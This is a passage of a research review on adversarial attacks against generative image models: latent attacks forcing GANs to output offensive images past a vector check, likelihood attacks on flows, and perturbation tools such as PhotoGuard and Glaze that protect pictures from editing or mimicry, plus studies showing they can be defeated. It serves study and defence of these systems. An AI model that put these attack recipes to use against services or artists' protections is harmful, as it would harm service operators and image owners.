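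The practical threat depends on what the attacker can do to the transmission. Lu and Chen assume the attacker only needs to see the decoder's outputs, but their attack follows the decoder's gradient, which requires a copy of the decoder or some way to estimate the gradient. An attacker who can replace the whole code also doesn't have to stay within the limit ε. The limit makes more sense for radio interference, where the attacker's power is limited, or if the receiver rejects unusual codes.

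### Making a GAN draw something it never learned

A standard GAN has no encoder to attack, but a web service may let users supply the latent vector from which the generator produces an image. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, consider an attacker who uses such a service to produce an offensive image, which the service then saves and shares. The attacker needs a copy of the generator, and could plausibly get one because some services run the generator on the user's device or use a published one.

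The service could reject vectors that don't look like random draws from the prior. To get past this check, the attacker minimises

distance(generator(z), target) + penalty(z)

The penalty compares the moments of the numbers in z with those of the prior. The first moment is the average of the numbers, the second is the average of their squares, and so on. For a standard Gaussian prior, the first four are 0, 1, 0 and 3. If the search doubled every number in a typical vector drawn from this prior, the second moment would rise to about 4 and the fourth to about 48. The penalty would push the numbers back towards their usual range.

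Pasquini and colleagues tested this on DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. They used 128 target images from outside the training data, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters. The table shows the mean squared error between the targets and the generated images. Pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, and the prior is Gaussian.

| Generator's training data | 100 latent numbers | 256 latent numbers | 512 latent numbers |
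|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| SVHN | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.044 |

The generators trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN produced recognisable copies of the targets, but the one trained on ColorMNIST failed. Pasquini and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the training images were more varied. Longer vectors also helped, probably because they can specify more detail. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, which is only six for each number in a 512-number vector.

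The attack also worked on conditional GANs, where the service chooses a class such as "horse" and the attacker controls only the vector. Some GANs built on ResNet, a deeper type of network, were much harder to attack, even when their training data were varied, and the reason is unclear.

All the Gaussian vectors behind these results passed a statistical test that should reject 5% of genuine vectors. This is slightly suspicious, since about six of 128 genuine vectors should fail. A service couldn't detect this from one vector but might from many. The test also ignores the order of the numbers, even though their order affects the picture. Checking the generated picture would be a more direct defence, but the scenario assumes the service checks only the vector.

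Vectors like these would almost never occur by chance. The attack therefore shows what someone can force a generator to produce, but gives little evidence about the quality of its ordinary samples.

### Raising and lowering a likelihood

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that don't fit. For example, a hospital could train a generative model on scans of healthy patients and flag any new scan that the model gives a low likelihood. An attacker could then cause a false alarm by altering a healthy scan to lower its likelihood, or hide a disease by altering a diseased scan to raise its likelihood.

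In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) carried out both attacks on two normalising flows, GLOW and RealNVP. They used projected gradient descent, as in attacks on classifiers, but replaced the classification loss with the likelihood. Their scores are negative log-likelihoods in bits per dimension, so a higher score means the model assigns the image a lower likelihood.

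The table gives GLOW's average scores on CIFAR-10 when the attacker tries to make ordinary images look unlikely. The columns show the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | No attack | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

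RealNVP was also vulnerable. On CelebA, a 50-step attack with pixel changes of up to 8 raised its score from 2.9 to 24.9, while random noise raised it only to 5.8.

Pope and colleagues also raised the likelihood of random noise images by changing each pixel by at most 8. GLOW gave one such image a score of 4.2, not far above the average of 3.4 for real photographs, where lower scores mean higher likelihood. Flow likelihoods can be unreliable even without an attacker. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that GLOW often gives images from an unrelated dataset a higher likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on.

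A Gaussian model shows why small changes can have such a large effect. If the data have variance λ in some direction, moving a distance d from the mean in that direction lowers the log-likelihood by

d² / (2λ)

Suppose two pixels vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.01. Starting from the mean, changing the first by 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005, while changing the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.5. An attacker starting there therefore lowers the likelihood most by changing the image in the direction in which the data vary least. Natural images vary little in many directions because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and this probably contributes to GLOW's sensitivity.

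Adversarial training increases the variance of a Gaussian model. In the simplest case that Pope and colleagues analyse, where the variance is the same in all directions, doubling it halves the effect of an attack. With ten dimensions, this also lowers the average log-likelihood of clean data by about 0.97. In their linear model, the defence fails completely if the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image, because retraining only shifts the model's mean and the attacker can repeat the attack.

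GLOW shows a similar trade-off, since adversarial training worsened its score on clean images from 3.4 to 4.7. Hybrid training, which uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images, avoided most of this loss. But these tests cover only attacks that make normal images look unlikely, so they don't show whether the hybrid model would catch an anomaly altered to look normal. A wider distribution could even make anomalies easier to hide.

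Pope and colleagues also report that images generated by a flow trained on attacked data can act as adversarial examples for a flow trained on clean data.

### A guaranteed minimum for a VAE's likelihood

A VAE that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. In *Provably robust deep generative models*, Condessa and Kolter (2020) therefore calculate a lower bound on a VAE's ELBO that holds for every perturbation up to a given maximum pixel change. They train the VAE to raise this bound instead of the ordinary ELBO, and call the result proVAE.

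Their method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a unit calculates 2a − 3b, and the attacker can set a and b anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The extremes are

- lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.0
- highest: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0

The next layer starts from this range, and so on through the encoder and decoder. The final ranges limit how large the reconstruction error and the KL term can become, which gives a lower bound on the ELBO. This bound is cautious because it allows every value to reach its extreme at once, even when no single image could produce all of these extremes.

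An attack that changed pixels by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) had the following effect on ten example MNIST digits.

| Model | ELBO before attack | ELBO after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | −28.3 | −114.0 |
| proVAE trained for changes of up to 0.01 | −31.1 | −59.1 |
| proVAE trained for changes of up to 0.1 | −41.3 | −50.1 |

Over the whole MNIST test set, the most robust model had an average ELBO of −43.4 and a guaranteed average of −54.5. The guarantee was much looser on CIFAR-10, at −296.5 compared with an ordinary ELBO of −138.6.

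Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8, so proVAE's guarantee covers much larger perturbations than the radius of 0.22 from Barrett and colleagues' Lipschitz method. However, proVAE limits how far the likelihood score can fall, while the Lipschitz method limits how far the reconstruction moves.

The guarantee also covers only attacks that lower the likelihood. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so a low ELBO doesn't rule out a high likelihood. Guaranteeing that an attack can't disguise an anomaly by raising its likelihood would require an upper bound. Condessa and Kolter leave such attacks to future work.

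Judging by eye, Condessa and Kolter found that the robust models also generated worse pictures. Digits from the more robust MNIST models were less sharp, and samples from the CIFAR-10 models degenerated into blurs.

### Reconstruction errors and contaminated training data

Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead of a likelihood, on the assumption that an autoencoder trained only on normal examples will reconstruct anything else badly. To fool such a detector, an attacker needs an anomaly that the autoencoder reconstructs well, or a normal input that it reconstructs badly.

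Detectors that rely on an autoencoder reconstructing unfamiliar images poorly can fail even without an attacker. *ARAE* (2020) gives an example in which an autoencoder trained only on handwritten 8s also reconstructs a 1 perfectly. The paper attributes this to brittle low-level features, which can describe almost any image and which an attacker can exploit. It addresses the problem with adversarial training, and the resulting detector was at least competitive with leading detectors on ordinary data and did much better than one of them on attacked data.

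A detector can also fail because of its training data. If a network monitor learns from traffic that contains a few intrusions, it may learn to treat similar intrusions as normal. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) calls this a widespread concern that researchers had not studied carefully in cybersecurity. It points to robust principal component analysis, which splits a dataset into a simple underlying pattern and a set of outliers, an idea other researchers have extended to autoencoders.

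Contaminated training data can affect generated samples too. Suppose we fit a Gaussian to data of which 99% come from a standard Gaussian and 1% have the value 20. The fitted standard deviation is about 2.2 instead of 1, so new samples are more spread out than most of the training data. This happens because maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model that gives any training example a tiny probability.

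A more flexible VAE, GAN or diffusion model could keep the contamination separate from the clean data. If it matched its training data perfectly, 1% of its samples would be contaminated and the rest would be fine. Real models probably fall between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the work on intrusion detection, which measures detection rather than sample quality.

Tampering during training doesn't always give an attacker much extra. Creswell and colleagues also learned their smile vector while the VAE was still training, and the classifier's confidence in the added smiles was again 0.98.

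### Adversarial training of diffusion models

Very little of this work measures the quality of ordinary samples. Besides the blurry proVAE samples, the main evidence comes from *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Wang, Yi and colleagues sought to improve the generated images rather than to stop an attacker.

During training, a diffusion model receives real images with a known amount of noise. But when it generates a picture, each step receives the output of the previous step, including any mistakes. Wang and colleagues treat these mistakes as small perturbations and train the model to handle the worst ones.

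An ordinary training input is

a × image + s × noise

where a and s depend on the step, and the model has to predict the noise. Adversarial training adds a small change δ, chosen to make the prediction as bad as possible. The model must then predict

noise + δ/s

This target makes the model treat δ as extra noise and remove it. If a pixel's noise is 0.8, s is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the correct prediction rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

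Adversarial training is usually slow because it needs several gradient calculations to find each perturbation before the model can learn from it. Wang and colleagues used each calculation to update both the perturbation and the model, which made training 2.6 times faster than the usual method.

They fine-tuned an existing diffusion model on 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet images and generated samples with two standard procedures, IDDPM and DDIM. The table shows the samples' FID (lower is better).

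| Training | IDDPM, 5 steps | IDDPM, 10 steps | IDDPM, 50 steps | DDIM, 5 steps | DDIM, 10 steps | DDIM, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.92 | 27.63 | 5.30 | 60.07 | 14.97 | 5.65 |
| More ordinary training | 78.87 | 27.82 | 5.26 | 60.32 | 15.04 | 5.48 |
| Training with extra random noise | 67.12 | 22.60 | 3.83 | 76.51 | 18.05 | 6.94 |
| Adversarial training | 45.65 | 19.18 | 4.01 | 43.04 | 12.15 | 4.67 |

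Adversarial training gave the best result in every column except IDDPM with 50 steps, where random noise was slightly better. The gains were largest with few steps, which fits the explanation, because fewer, larger steps produce larger errors. Extending ordinary training barely changed the scores, so the improvement didn't come just from longer training.

The method also helped a Stable Diffusion-based text-to-image model that generates pictures in only a few steps. With eight steps, its FID fell from 12.62 to 10.68, and its pictures matched their captions about as well as before.

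By contrast, proVAE's samples got worse as it became more robust. A likely reason for the difference is that small errors arise whenever a diffusion model generates a picture, so learning to correct them helps even without an attack. A VAE generates a picture by decoding a random code once, so robustness to altered input images doesn't help it do that.

Despite the paper's title, its main experiments don't include an attacker, so the better FIDs don't show that the model would resist deliberate changes to its inputs. Other researchers use diffusion models to protect classifiers, for instance by generating extra images for adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) continues this work using a diffusion model's internal features.

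## How vulnerable are the encoders inside image generators and compression systems?

Stable Diffusion and similar image generators work on the latent codes of a VAE, so a perturbation that changes a picture's code can change everything the generator then does with that picture. The person adding the perturbation is often the picture's owner, who wants to stop others from editing or imitating it.

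### How a latent diffusion model uses its autoencoder

When someone edits an existing picture with one of these generators, called latent diffusion models, the process has four steps:

1. The encoder compresses the picture into a latent code.
2. The software adds random noise to the code. More noise leaves more room for changes.
3. A second network, the denoiser, removes the noise over many steps, guided by the user's text prompt.
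4. The decoder turns the finished code into a picture.

To generate a picture from text alone, the model starts at step 3 with pure noise, so there is no input image to perturb. The encoder matters when the model edits a picture or learns from one.

Engineers train the autoencoder first, then train the denoiser on its codes. After training, the software usually uses the mean code instead of sampling one.

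The KL term seems to have had little influence on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Stable Diffusion multiplies every code by 0.18215 to bring the standard deviation to about 1, so the raw codes must have a standard deviation of about 1/0.18215, or 5.5. A KL term with its full weight would have kept it close to the prior's standard deviation of 1.

A small KL weight also allows very narrow posteriors. In Kumar and Poole's formula, for example, a weight of one millionth and a decoder multiplier of 1 give a posterior standard deviation of 0.001. Training with so little noise hardly protects the model.

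### What the owner of a picture wants

A stranger can misuse a published picture in two main ways. One is to edit it, for instance by placing the people in a photograph in a different scene. The other is to teach a generator to imitate an artist, either by fine-tuning (training the model further on a few of the artist's works) or by textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a new "word" for the style or object in the pictures.

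The owner can defend an image by adding a small perturbation before publishing it. The defence works if the stranger's output is bad enough in any way, but the owner has to choose the perturbation without knowing which model or settings the stranger will use.

### PhotoGuard

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which protects photographs from editing. Its simpler version, the encoder attack, looks for the change d that minimises

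‖encoder(x + d) − z_target‖²

while no pixel changes by more than a fixed limit. This is the latent attack with an L2 distance and a hard limit instead of a penalty. The target code can be that of a plain grey image, so the generator starts its edit from something close to grey. Salman and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran the search for 200 steps.

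The encoder attack doesn't stop the generator from following the text prompt. In one example, the user asks the generator to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. The result has visible flaws, but it does show the men in wedding suits.

PhotoGuard's diffusion attack therefore targets the final output:

‖generator(x + d) − x_target‖²

In the same example, the wedding suits disappear. This attack takes much more computation and memory because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. The full calculation exceeded the memory of a 40 GB graphics card, so Salman and colleagues used only a few of the steps.

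One test compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the unprotected originals, using SSIM, a similarity score where lower means better protection. The SSIM was 0.58 for the encoder attack, 0.50 for the diffusion attack and 0.75 for random noise of the same intensity. The reported FIDs were 131, 168 and 83 respectively, but 60 images are far too few for a reliable FID.

For each picture, they searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused that seed on the protected copy. This helps isolate the effect of the perturbation, but a real user could try many seeds on the protected copy and keep the best result.

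### AdvDM

AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, designed to protect paintings, needs no target image. It tries to make the painting improbable under the diffusion model, much as Pope and colleagues lowered the likelihoods of normalising flows. A diffusion model's likelihood is impractical to calculate, so AdvDM raises the training loss instead:

average of ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖²

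At each step, the algorithm draws a random amount of noise, adds it to the painting's code and measures the denoiser's error. It then changes every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that increases the error. The random draws make the perturbation work across many noise levels. By default, the algorithm takes 40 steps and limits the total change to 8/255.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with textual inversion on photographs of aeroplanes. The table shows how the generated images changed with the perturbation limit. Good protection means a high FID and a low precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that resemble the real ones.

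| Largest pixel change | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 117 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240 | 0.001 |

A change of 2/255 more than halved the precision but left the FID almost the same, so FID alone would not have shown the effect. The scores may also exaggerate the protection somewhat, because the evaluation compares the generated images with the perturbed photographs rather than the originals, and the Inception network behind FID can be affected by perturbations.

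More steps gave stronger protection but took longer. With a limit of 8/255, 10 steps took about 2 seconds per image and gave an FID of 123, while 1,000 steps took nearly 3 minutes and gave 212.

### Glaze

In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) expected an image generator's encoder to be hard to attack. They cite early attacks on VAEs, which were less effective than attacks on classifiers. Their explanation is that a face-recognition network mainly keeps information about identity. A generator's encoder also has to keep the objects, colours, layout and style, so it takes a large perturbation to shift them all at once.

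Their tool, Glaze, therefore tries to shift only the style:

1. Choose a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own.
2. Use an image generator to repaint the artwork in that style, with the same subject and composition.
3. Search for a perturbation that gives the original artwork the same code as the repainted version.

The search minimises

‖encoder(x + d) − encoder(repainted x)‖² + α · max(visible change − p, 0)

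The two pictures have the same content, so their codes differ mostly in style. LPIPS measures the visible change by using a neural network to estimate how different the two pictures look to people. The penalty is zero until the LPIPS score exceeds p, usually 0.05.

Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the works of living and historical artists and asked other artists to rate the imitations. For the living artists, raters judged the protection successful or very successful about 5% of the time without Glaze and 94% of the time with it. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post pictures with this level of perturbation.

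Because a generator's output changes continuously, the protection can work by shifting the style only partway to the target. The resulting mix of two styles can be useless to an imitator.

Shan and colleagues also tested an imitator who tries many random seeds. With 100 images per prompt, at least one matched the artist's genre in only 4.3% of cases. Those images tended to be of lower quality, and 94% of artists still considered the protection successful.

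Glaze also worked when the artist and the imitator used different encoders. Shan and colleagues calculated perturbations using two VQ-VAEs and fine-tuned a generator that had a continuous autoencoder. Raters still judged the protection successful over 90% of the time. It worked slightly better when the artist's and imitator's encoders were trained on the same data.

### Is the encoder weaker than the denoiser?

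AdvDM calculates its perturbations through both the encoder and the denoiser, so its success doesn't show which one is responsible. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* that the encoder is responsible, based on three findings.

First, the codes changed far more than the pixels. After both were normalised, the largest change in the code could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. This was true for AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, which combines an attack on the encoder with an attack on the denoiser's error.

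Second, the flaws in the edited pictures also appeared when Xue and colleagues encoded and decoded the protected picture without the denoiser. If this reconstruction was blurred or contained the target pattern, the edit had the same flaw.

Third, the denoiser was hard to fool directly. It still predicted the noise reasonably well when the researchers altered the code itself, even though they allowed changes nearly ten times as large as those allowed for pixels.

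The third finding is the least certain, because Xue and colleagues describe the denoiser's gradients as weak and unstable, and an attack can fail on weak gradients even when the model is vulnerable. The second finding doesn't have this problem, because it shows that existing perturbations work by disrupting the encoder, but it doesn't rule out a different perturbation that exploits the denoiser.

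PhotoGuard's diffusion attack did more damage than its encoder attack, but its perturbation also passes through the encoder. The diffusion attack could be stronger just because it is optimized to find the change in the encoder's output that most affects the final picture.

If the denoiser contributes little, it should be possible to leave out most of its gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of AdvDM's loss is the product of

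- the error in the predicted noise
- how the prediction changes with the code
- how the code changes with the pixels

Xue and colleagues used a shortcut called score distillation sampling (SDS), which drops the middle factor. The shortcut reduced the time per image from about 65 to 30 seconds and halved the memory use. The FID of lightly edited pictures fell only from 252 to 243, so the protection was nearly as strong.

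They also tried perturbations that reduce the denoiser's error instead of increasing it. Surprisingly, this also protects pictures, because it blurs the edits. The table compares this version, SDS(−), with the other methods at a pixel limit of 16/255. PhotoGuard here means only the encoder attack. The FID scores are for light edits, and higher scores in the last two columns mean better protection.

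| Protection | Time per image | Memory | FID of edits | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62 | 1.16 |
| AdvDM | 65 s | 16 GB | 252 | 2.03 |
| Mist | 65 s | 16 GB | 347 | 3.19 |
| PhotoGuard | 30 s | 8 GB | 342 | 3.23 |
| SDS(−) | 30 s | 8 GB | 206 | 4.34 |

People rated SDS(−) highest, although it had the lowest FID of the four protections. This is another case where FID and human judgement disagree, which makes a ranking by FID hard to trust. PhotoGuard did about as well as Mist without targeting the denoiser at all, which fits the claim that these protections work mainly through the encoder.

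The ranking also depends on the task. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) reports that PhotoGuard's perturbations work against image editing but fail against textual inversion, and that combining two kinds of attack protects against both. Xue and colleagues add that PhotoGuard needs a carefully designed target image to work against textual inversion.

A generator's encoder can be easier to attack than its denoiser, as Xue and colleagues found, and still be harder to fool than a classifier, as Shan and colleagues found when they compared it with face-recognition networks.

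### Diffusion models that work on pixels

If the encoder is the weak point, a diffusion model without one should be more robust. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tested this by running similar gradient attacks on diffusion models that work on latent codes and on ones that work directly on pixels. The table shows edit quality before and after perturbations of up to 16/255. A large rise in FID or a large fall in SSIM means the attack worked.

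| Model | Works on | FID: clean | FID: attacked | SSIM: clean | SSIM: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 226 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Diffusion Transformer (DiT) | Codes | 131 | 220 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixels | 186 | 188 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixels | 85 | 86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

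The attack raised Stable Diffusion's FID by 181 but changed the FIDs of the pixel models by only 1 or 2. It still had some effect on the pixel models, lowering SSIM by 0.09 for Guided Diffusion and 0.08 for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF.

Xue and Chen argue that a denoiser can easily ignore a small perturbation because it learns to cope with random noise. Suppose an edit adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pixel change of 0.06 is small by comparison, but if an encoder first amplifies it tenfold to 0.6, it is larger than the noise and much harder for the denoiser to remove.

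The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models differ in training data, architecture and image size. The attacks also come from research on latent diffusion models, and one designed for pixel models might do better. Xue and Chen tried an attack through the whole generation process, and it failed too, but weak gradients could hide a vulnerability in a long chain of denoising steps.

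### Why the protections can fail

The protections may work against the model and settings their designers had in mind but fail against others. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoiser, on works by five historical and five contemporary artists. Simple techniques already widely available greatly weakened all three, and they conclude that the tools give artists a false sense of security.

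Their main argument doesn't depend on any particular technique. An artist has to publish first, and can't change the protection on a picture already downloaded. An imitator can then try one method after another, including methods invented after the picture was published. Even small differences in how the imitator trained the model weakened Glaze before anyone deliberately tried to defeat it.

Shan and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion after testing several countermeasures themselves. In most of those tests, artists still rated the protection successful at least 85% of the time. The results differ partly because Hönig and colleagues used other variants of the countermeasures and a different training setup. The two groups also measured success differently. The artists in Shan and colleagues' study counted a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze, whereas Hönig and colleagues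 asked online workers to compare each imitation with one made from unprotected art, judging quality and style separately.

Online workers serving as judges may miss differences that an artist would notice, as the Glaze team had pointed out. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to take part in a study about the limits of these tools. The researchers argue that non-artists' opinions matter too, because non-artists buy art.

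Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publication. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. Hönig and colleagues also tested updated versions of Glaze and Mist released after the main study and found them similarly ineffective.

Glaze's developers, Shan and colleagues, told users that future attacks could defeat it, and they see it as a first step while artists wait for legal and regulatory measures. Even a perfect tool couldn't protect works that imitators had downloaded before it existed.

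Salman and colleagues also warned that cropping, filters or a newer model might defeat PhotoGuard. They proposed that the companies that build image generators offer the protection themselves. A company could train each new model to respond to existing perturbations, so that old pictures stay protected. Owners would then no longer be at a disadvantage because they have to act first, but only against models whose developers cooperate.

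Another problem is that, according to *MIRAGE* (2026), most powerful image editors are now available only through an interface that hides their internal workings. An image owner can't calculate gradients through a hidden encoder, so they have to design the perturbation on a different encoder and hope it transfers. Glaze has worked across different encoders, so transfer is possible, but it may not work on a current commercial editor.

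### Do discrete codes block small perturbations?

A VQ-VAE builds its code from a fixed list of entries called codewords. Some image generators use a similar encoder, called an image tokenizer, to turn a picture into a sequence of codeword numbers that a model can process like the words of a sentence.

Replacing the encoder's output with the nearest codeword can remove a small perturbation or make it larger. Suppose the codewords are the whole numbers and an attack shifts the output by 0.1. A shift from 0.30 to 0.40 has no effect, because both values round to 0. But a shift from 0.48 to 0.58 changes the codeword from 0 to 1, which is ten times as large as the shift itself.

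If the outputs are spread evenly between the codewords, a shift of 0.1 causes a jump of size 1 in 10% of cases. The average movement is therefore 0.1, the same as without the codewords. Quantisation alone concentrates the effect of a perturbation in a few large jumps without reducing the average. An attacker who knows the encoder can do more damage by targeting the parts of the code that are already close to a boundary.

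Training can make the encoder harder to attack. A VQ-VAE's training loss includes a commitment term, which pulls the encoder's outputs towards their codewords and away from the boundaries between them. In the example, if every output is within 0.2 of a whole number, a shift must be at least 0.3 to cause a jump.

The best evidence comes from radio signals rather than images. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, a VQ-VAE protected a classifier much better than an ordinary VAE did. However, the attacker seems to have used only the classifier's gradients, without accounting for the VQ-VAE in front of it. The result therefore shows that the VQ-VAE removed perturbations designed for the classifier, but does not show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

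Another experiment in the same study comes closer to an adaptive attack, because the attacker targets a classifier that includes the codewords. With perturbations of up to 0.1, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to about 33% for the ordinary classifier and about 90% for the version with codewords. The ordinary classifier was slightly more accurate at very small perturbations and without an attack (100% versus 99.5%).

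These models choose their codewords partly at random, which makes the boundaries less sharp. The probability of choosing a codeword is proportional to

exp(−squared distance to the codeword)

Suppose two codewords are at 0 and 3, and the encoder's output is 1. The chance of randomly selecting the wrong one, 3, is about 5%. If an attack moves the output to 1.25, the chance rises to about 18%, although 0 is still clearly closer. Random selection therefore allows a small perturbation to have some effect, and it gives the attacker a smooth probability to optimize.

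The codewords change under attack. The study measures this by counting the codewords that appear only after an attack and dividing by the number that change anyway when the model encodes the same signal twice. The classifier's codes changed less than the VQ-VAE's, yet the VQ-VAE gave slightly better protection. As with continuous VAEs, a smaller change in the code doesn't guarantee less damage to the result.

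It isn't clear how far these findings apply to image tokenizers. Radio signals of six known types are much simpler than photographs, and a classifier only needs the VQ-VAE to preserve the type of signal, while an image generator also needs the details. The Glaze experiments suggest that discrete codes don't make the encoder unusual, since perturbations calculated on VQ-VAEs also fooled a continuous encoder. But they don't show how often such perturbations change the codewords.

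### Compression: ruined pictures and larger files

A learned compression system typically encodes an image, rounds the code to a limited set of values and stores those values in as few bits as possible. An attacker can try to make the decoded image wrong, as in the kitten scenario, or make the file larger.

To ruin the image, the attacker can use an output attack that includes the rounding step:

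maximise ‖decoder(round(encoder(x + d))) − x‖, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ δ

Rounding blocks the ordinary gradient, so the attacker has to replace the rounding with a smooth substitute while searching for a perturbation. The actual rounding can then hide or enlarge that perturbation, as codewords do.

Attacks on file size exploit the way compression saves space. An efficient system gives common values short descriptions and rare values long ones. Ideally, a value with probability p takes

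−log₂(p) bits

A value with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to store, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. An attacker who pushes the code towards rare values therefore makes the file larger, even if the decoded picture still looks fine. This could waste storage or slow down a network.

The file-size attack is the same as lowering the image's likelihood, so Pope and colleagues' results for GLOW give an idea of the possible effect. They measured GLOW's scores in bits per dimension, which is also the ideal file size per pixel value. For a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 pixel values, the scores correspond to these sizes:

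| Image | Bits per value | Ideal file size |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 8 | 3.1 kB |
| Compressed, no attack | 3.4 | 1.3 kB |
| Compressed, pixel changes of up to 1/255 | 6.3 | 2.4 kB |
| Compressed, pixel changes of up to 2/255 | 14 | 5.4 kB |

A change of at most two brightness levels would make the compressed file larger than the uncompressed one. Pope and colleagues didn't build a compression system, and a practical one might limit how many bits it uses for a rare value. GLOW is a normalising flow, so a VAE-based system could respond differently.

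An attack that inflates the file size is easier to contain than one that makes the receiver decode the wrong picture. The sender can see the file size immediately and store the image uncompressed whenever that takes less space. One extra bit tells the receiver which format to expect. Training on attacked images should also help. With GLOW's hybrid training, an attack with changes of up to 2/255 would produce a file of 1.9 kB instead of 5.4 kB, while an ordinary image would take only slightly more space than before.

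A system can also avoid the problem by using the same number of bits for every input. The VQ-VAE in the radio study describes each signal with 64 codewords from a list of 128. Each choice takes 7 bits, so every signal takes 64 × 7 = 448 bits, compared with 65,536 bits uncompressed. A perturbation can't make this file larger, but it can still change the reconstructed signal. The drawback of a fixed size is that the system can't use fewer bits for simple inputs.

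## Why has robustness research concentrated on classifiers?

Most work on attacking the encoders inside image generators dates from 2023 or later, ten years after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for classifiers. In between, few researchers studied attacks on VAEs. Researchers have offered a few reasons for this, and others can be inferred from how the two lines of work developed.

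### Evidence of the imbalance

In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues published an attack on autoencoders. They knew of no earlier one, and they called attacks on classifiers "much better-studied". Kos and colleagues, working at about the same time, knew of no earlier attack on any generative model. In 2018, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues still described attacks on autoencoders as "mostly unexplored". Willetts and colleagues then found only a few attacks on VAEs and little progress on defences. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues were still proposing basic ways to measure the damage from attacks.

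Over five years, several research groups observed that the robustness of generative models was neglected. They had a reason to say so, since it made their own work look more original, but people who worked on classifiers had the opposite complaint. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes a "deluge" of papers proposing defences.

The best-known count of papers on adversarial examples comes from a list kept by Nicholas Carlini. Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000 on a page last updated in November 2019. By June 2021 it was more than 3,000, according to a later update of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of it. The list grew by roughly 100 papers a month between the first two dates and roughly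 200 a month after that. These totals don't separate classifiers from generative models, and no count that does seems to exist, so the size of the imbalance is unknown.

### A label gives a clear test of success

In the most direct explanation from within the field, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that attacks on autoencoders were unexplored "possibly because those attacks are hard both to perform and to assess".

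The difficulty of assessing attacks on autoencoders also makes them harder to find. To find a small perturbation that fools a classifier, an attacker can tune the penalty C by bisection, trying a value, checking whether the label has changed, and discarding the half of the range that can't contain the answer. Ten tries narrow the range about a thousandfold. Autoencoders have no such yes-or-no test, so Tabacof and colleagues had to try many values of C for every pair of images.

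This makes experiments much larger. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' 72 test combinations, 20 image pairs and 51 values of C add up to 73,440 searches.

The yes-or-no test also gives classifier researchers a simple score called robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within an agreed limit. For small colour photographs, the usual limit is a change of 8/255 to each pixel. Researchers chose such limits so that the true label should stay the same, which makes any change in the classifier's label a mistake.

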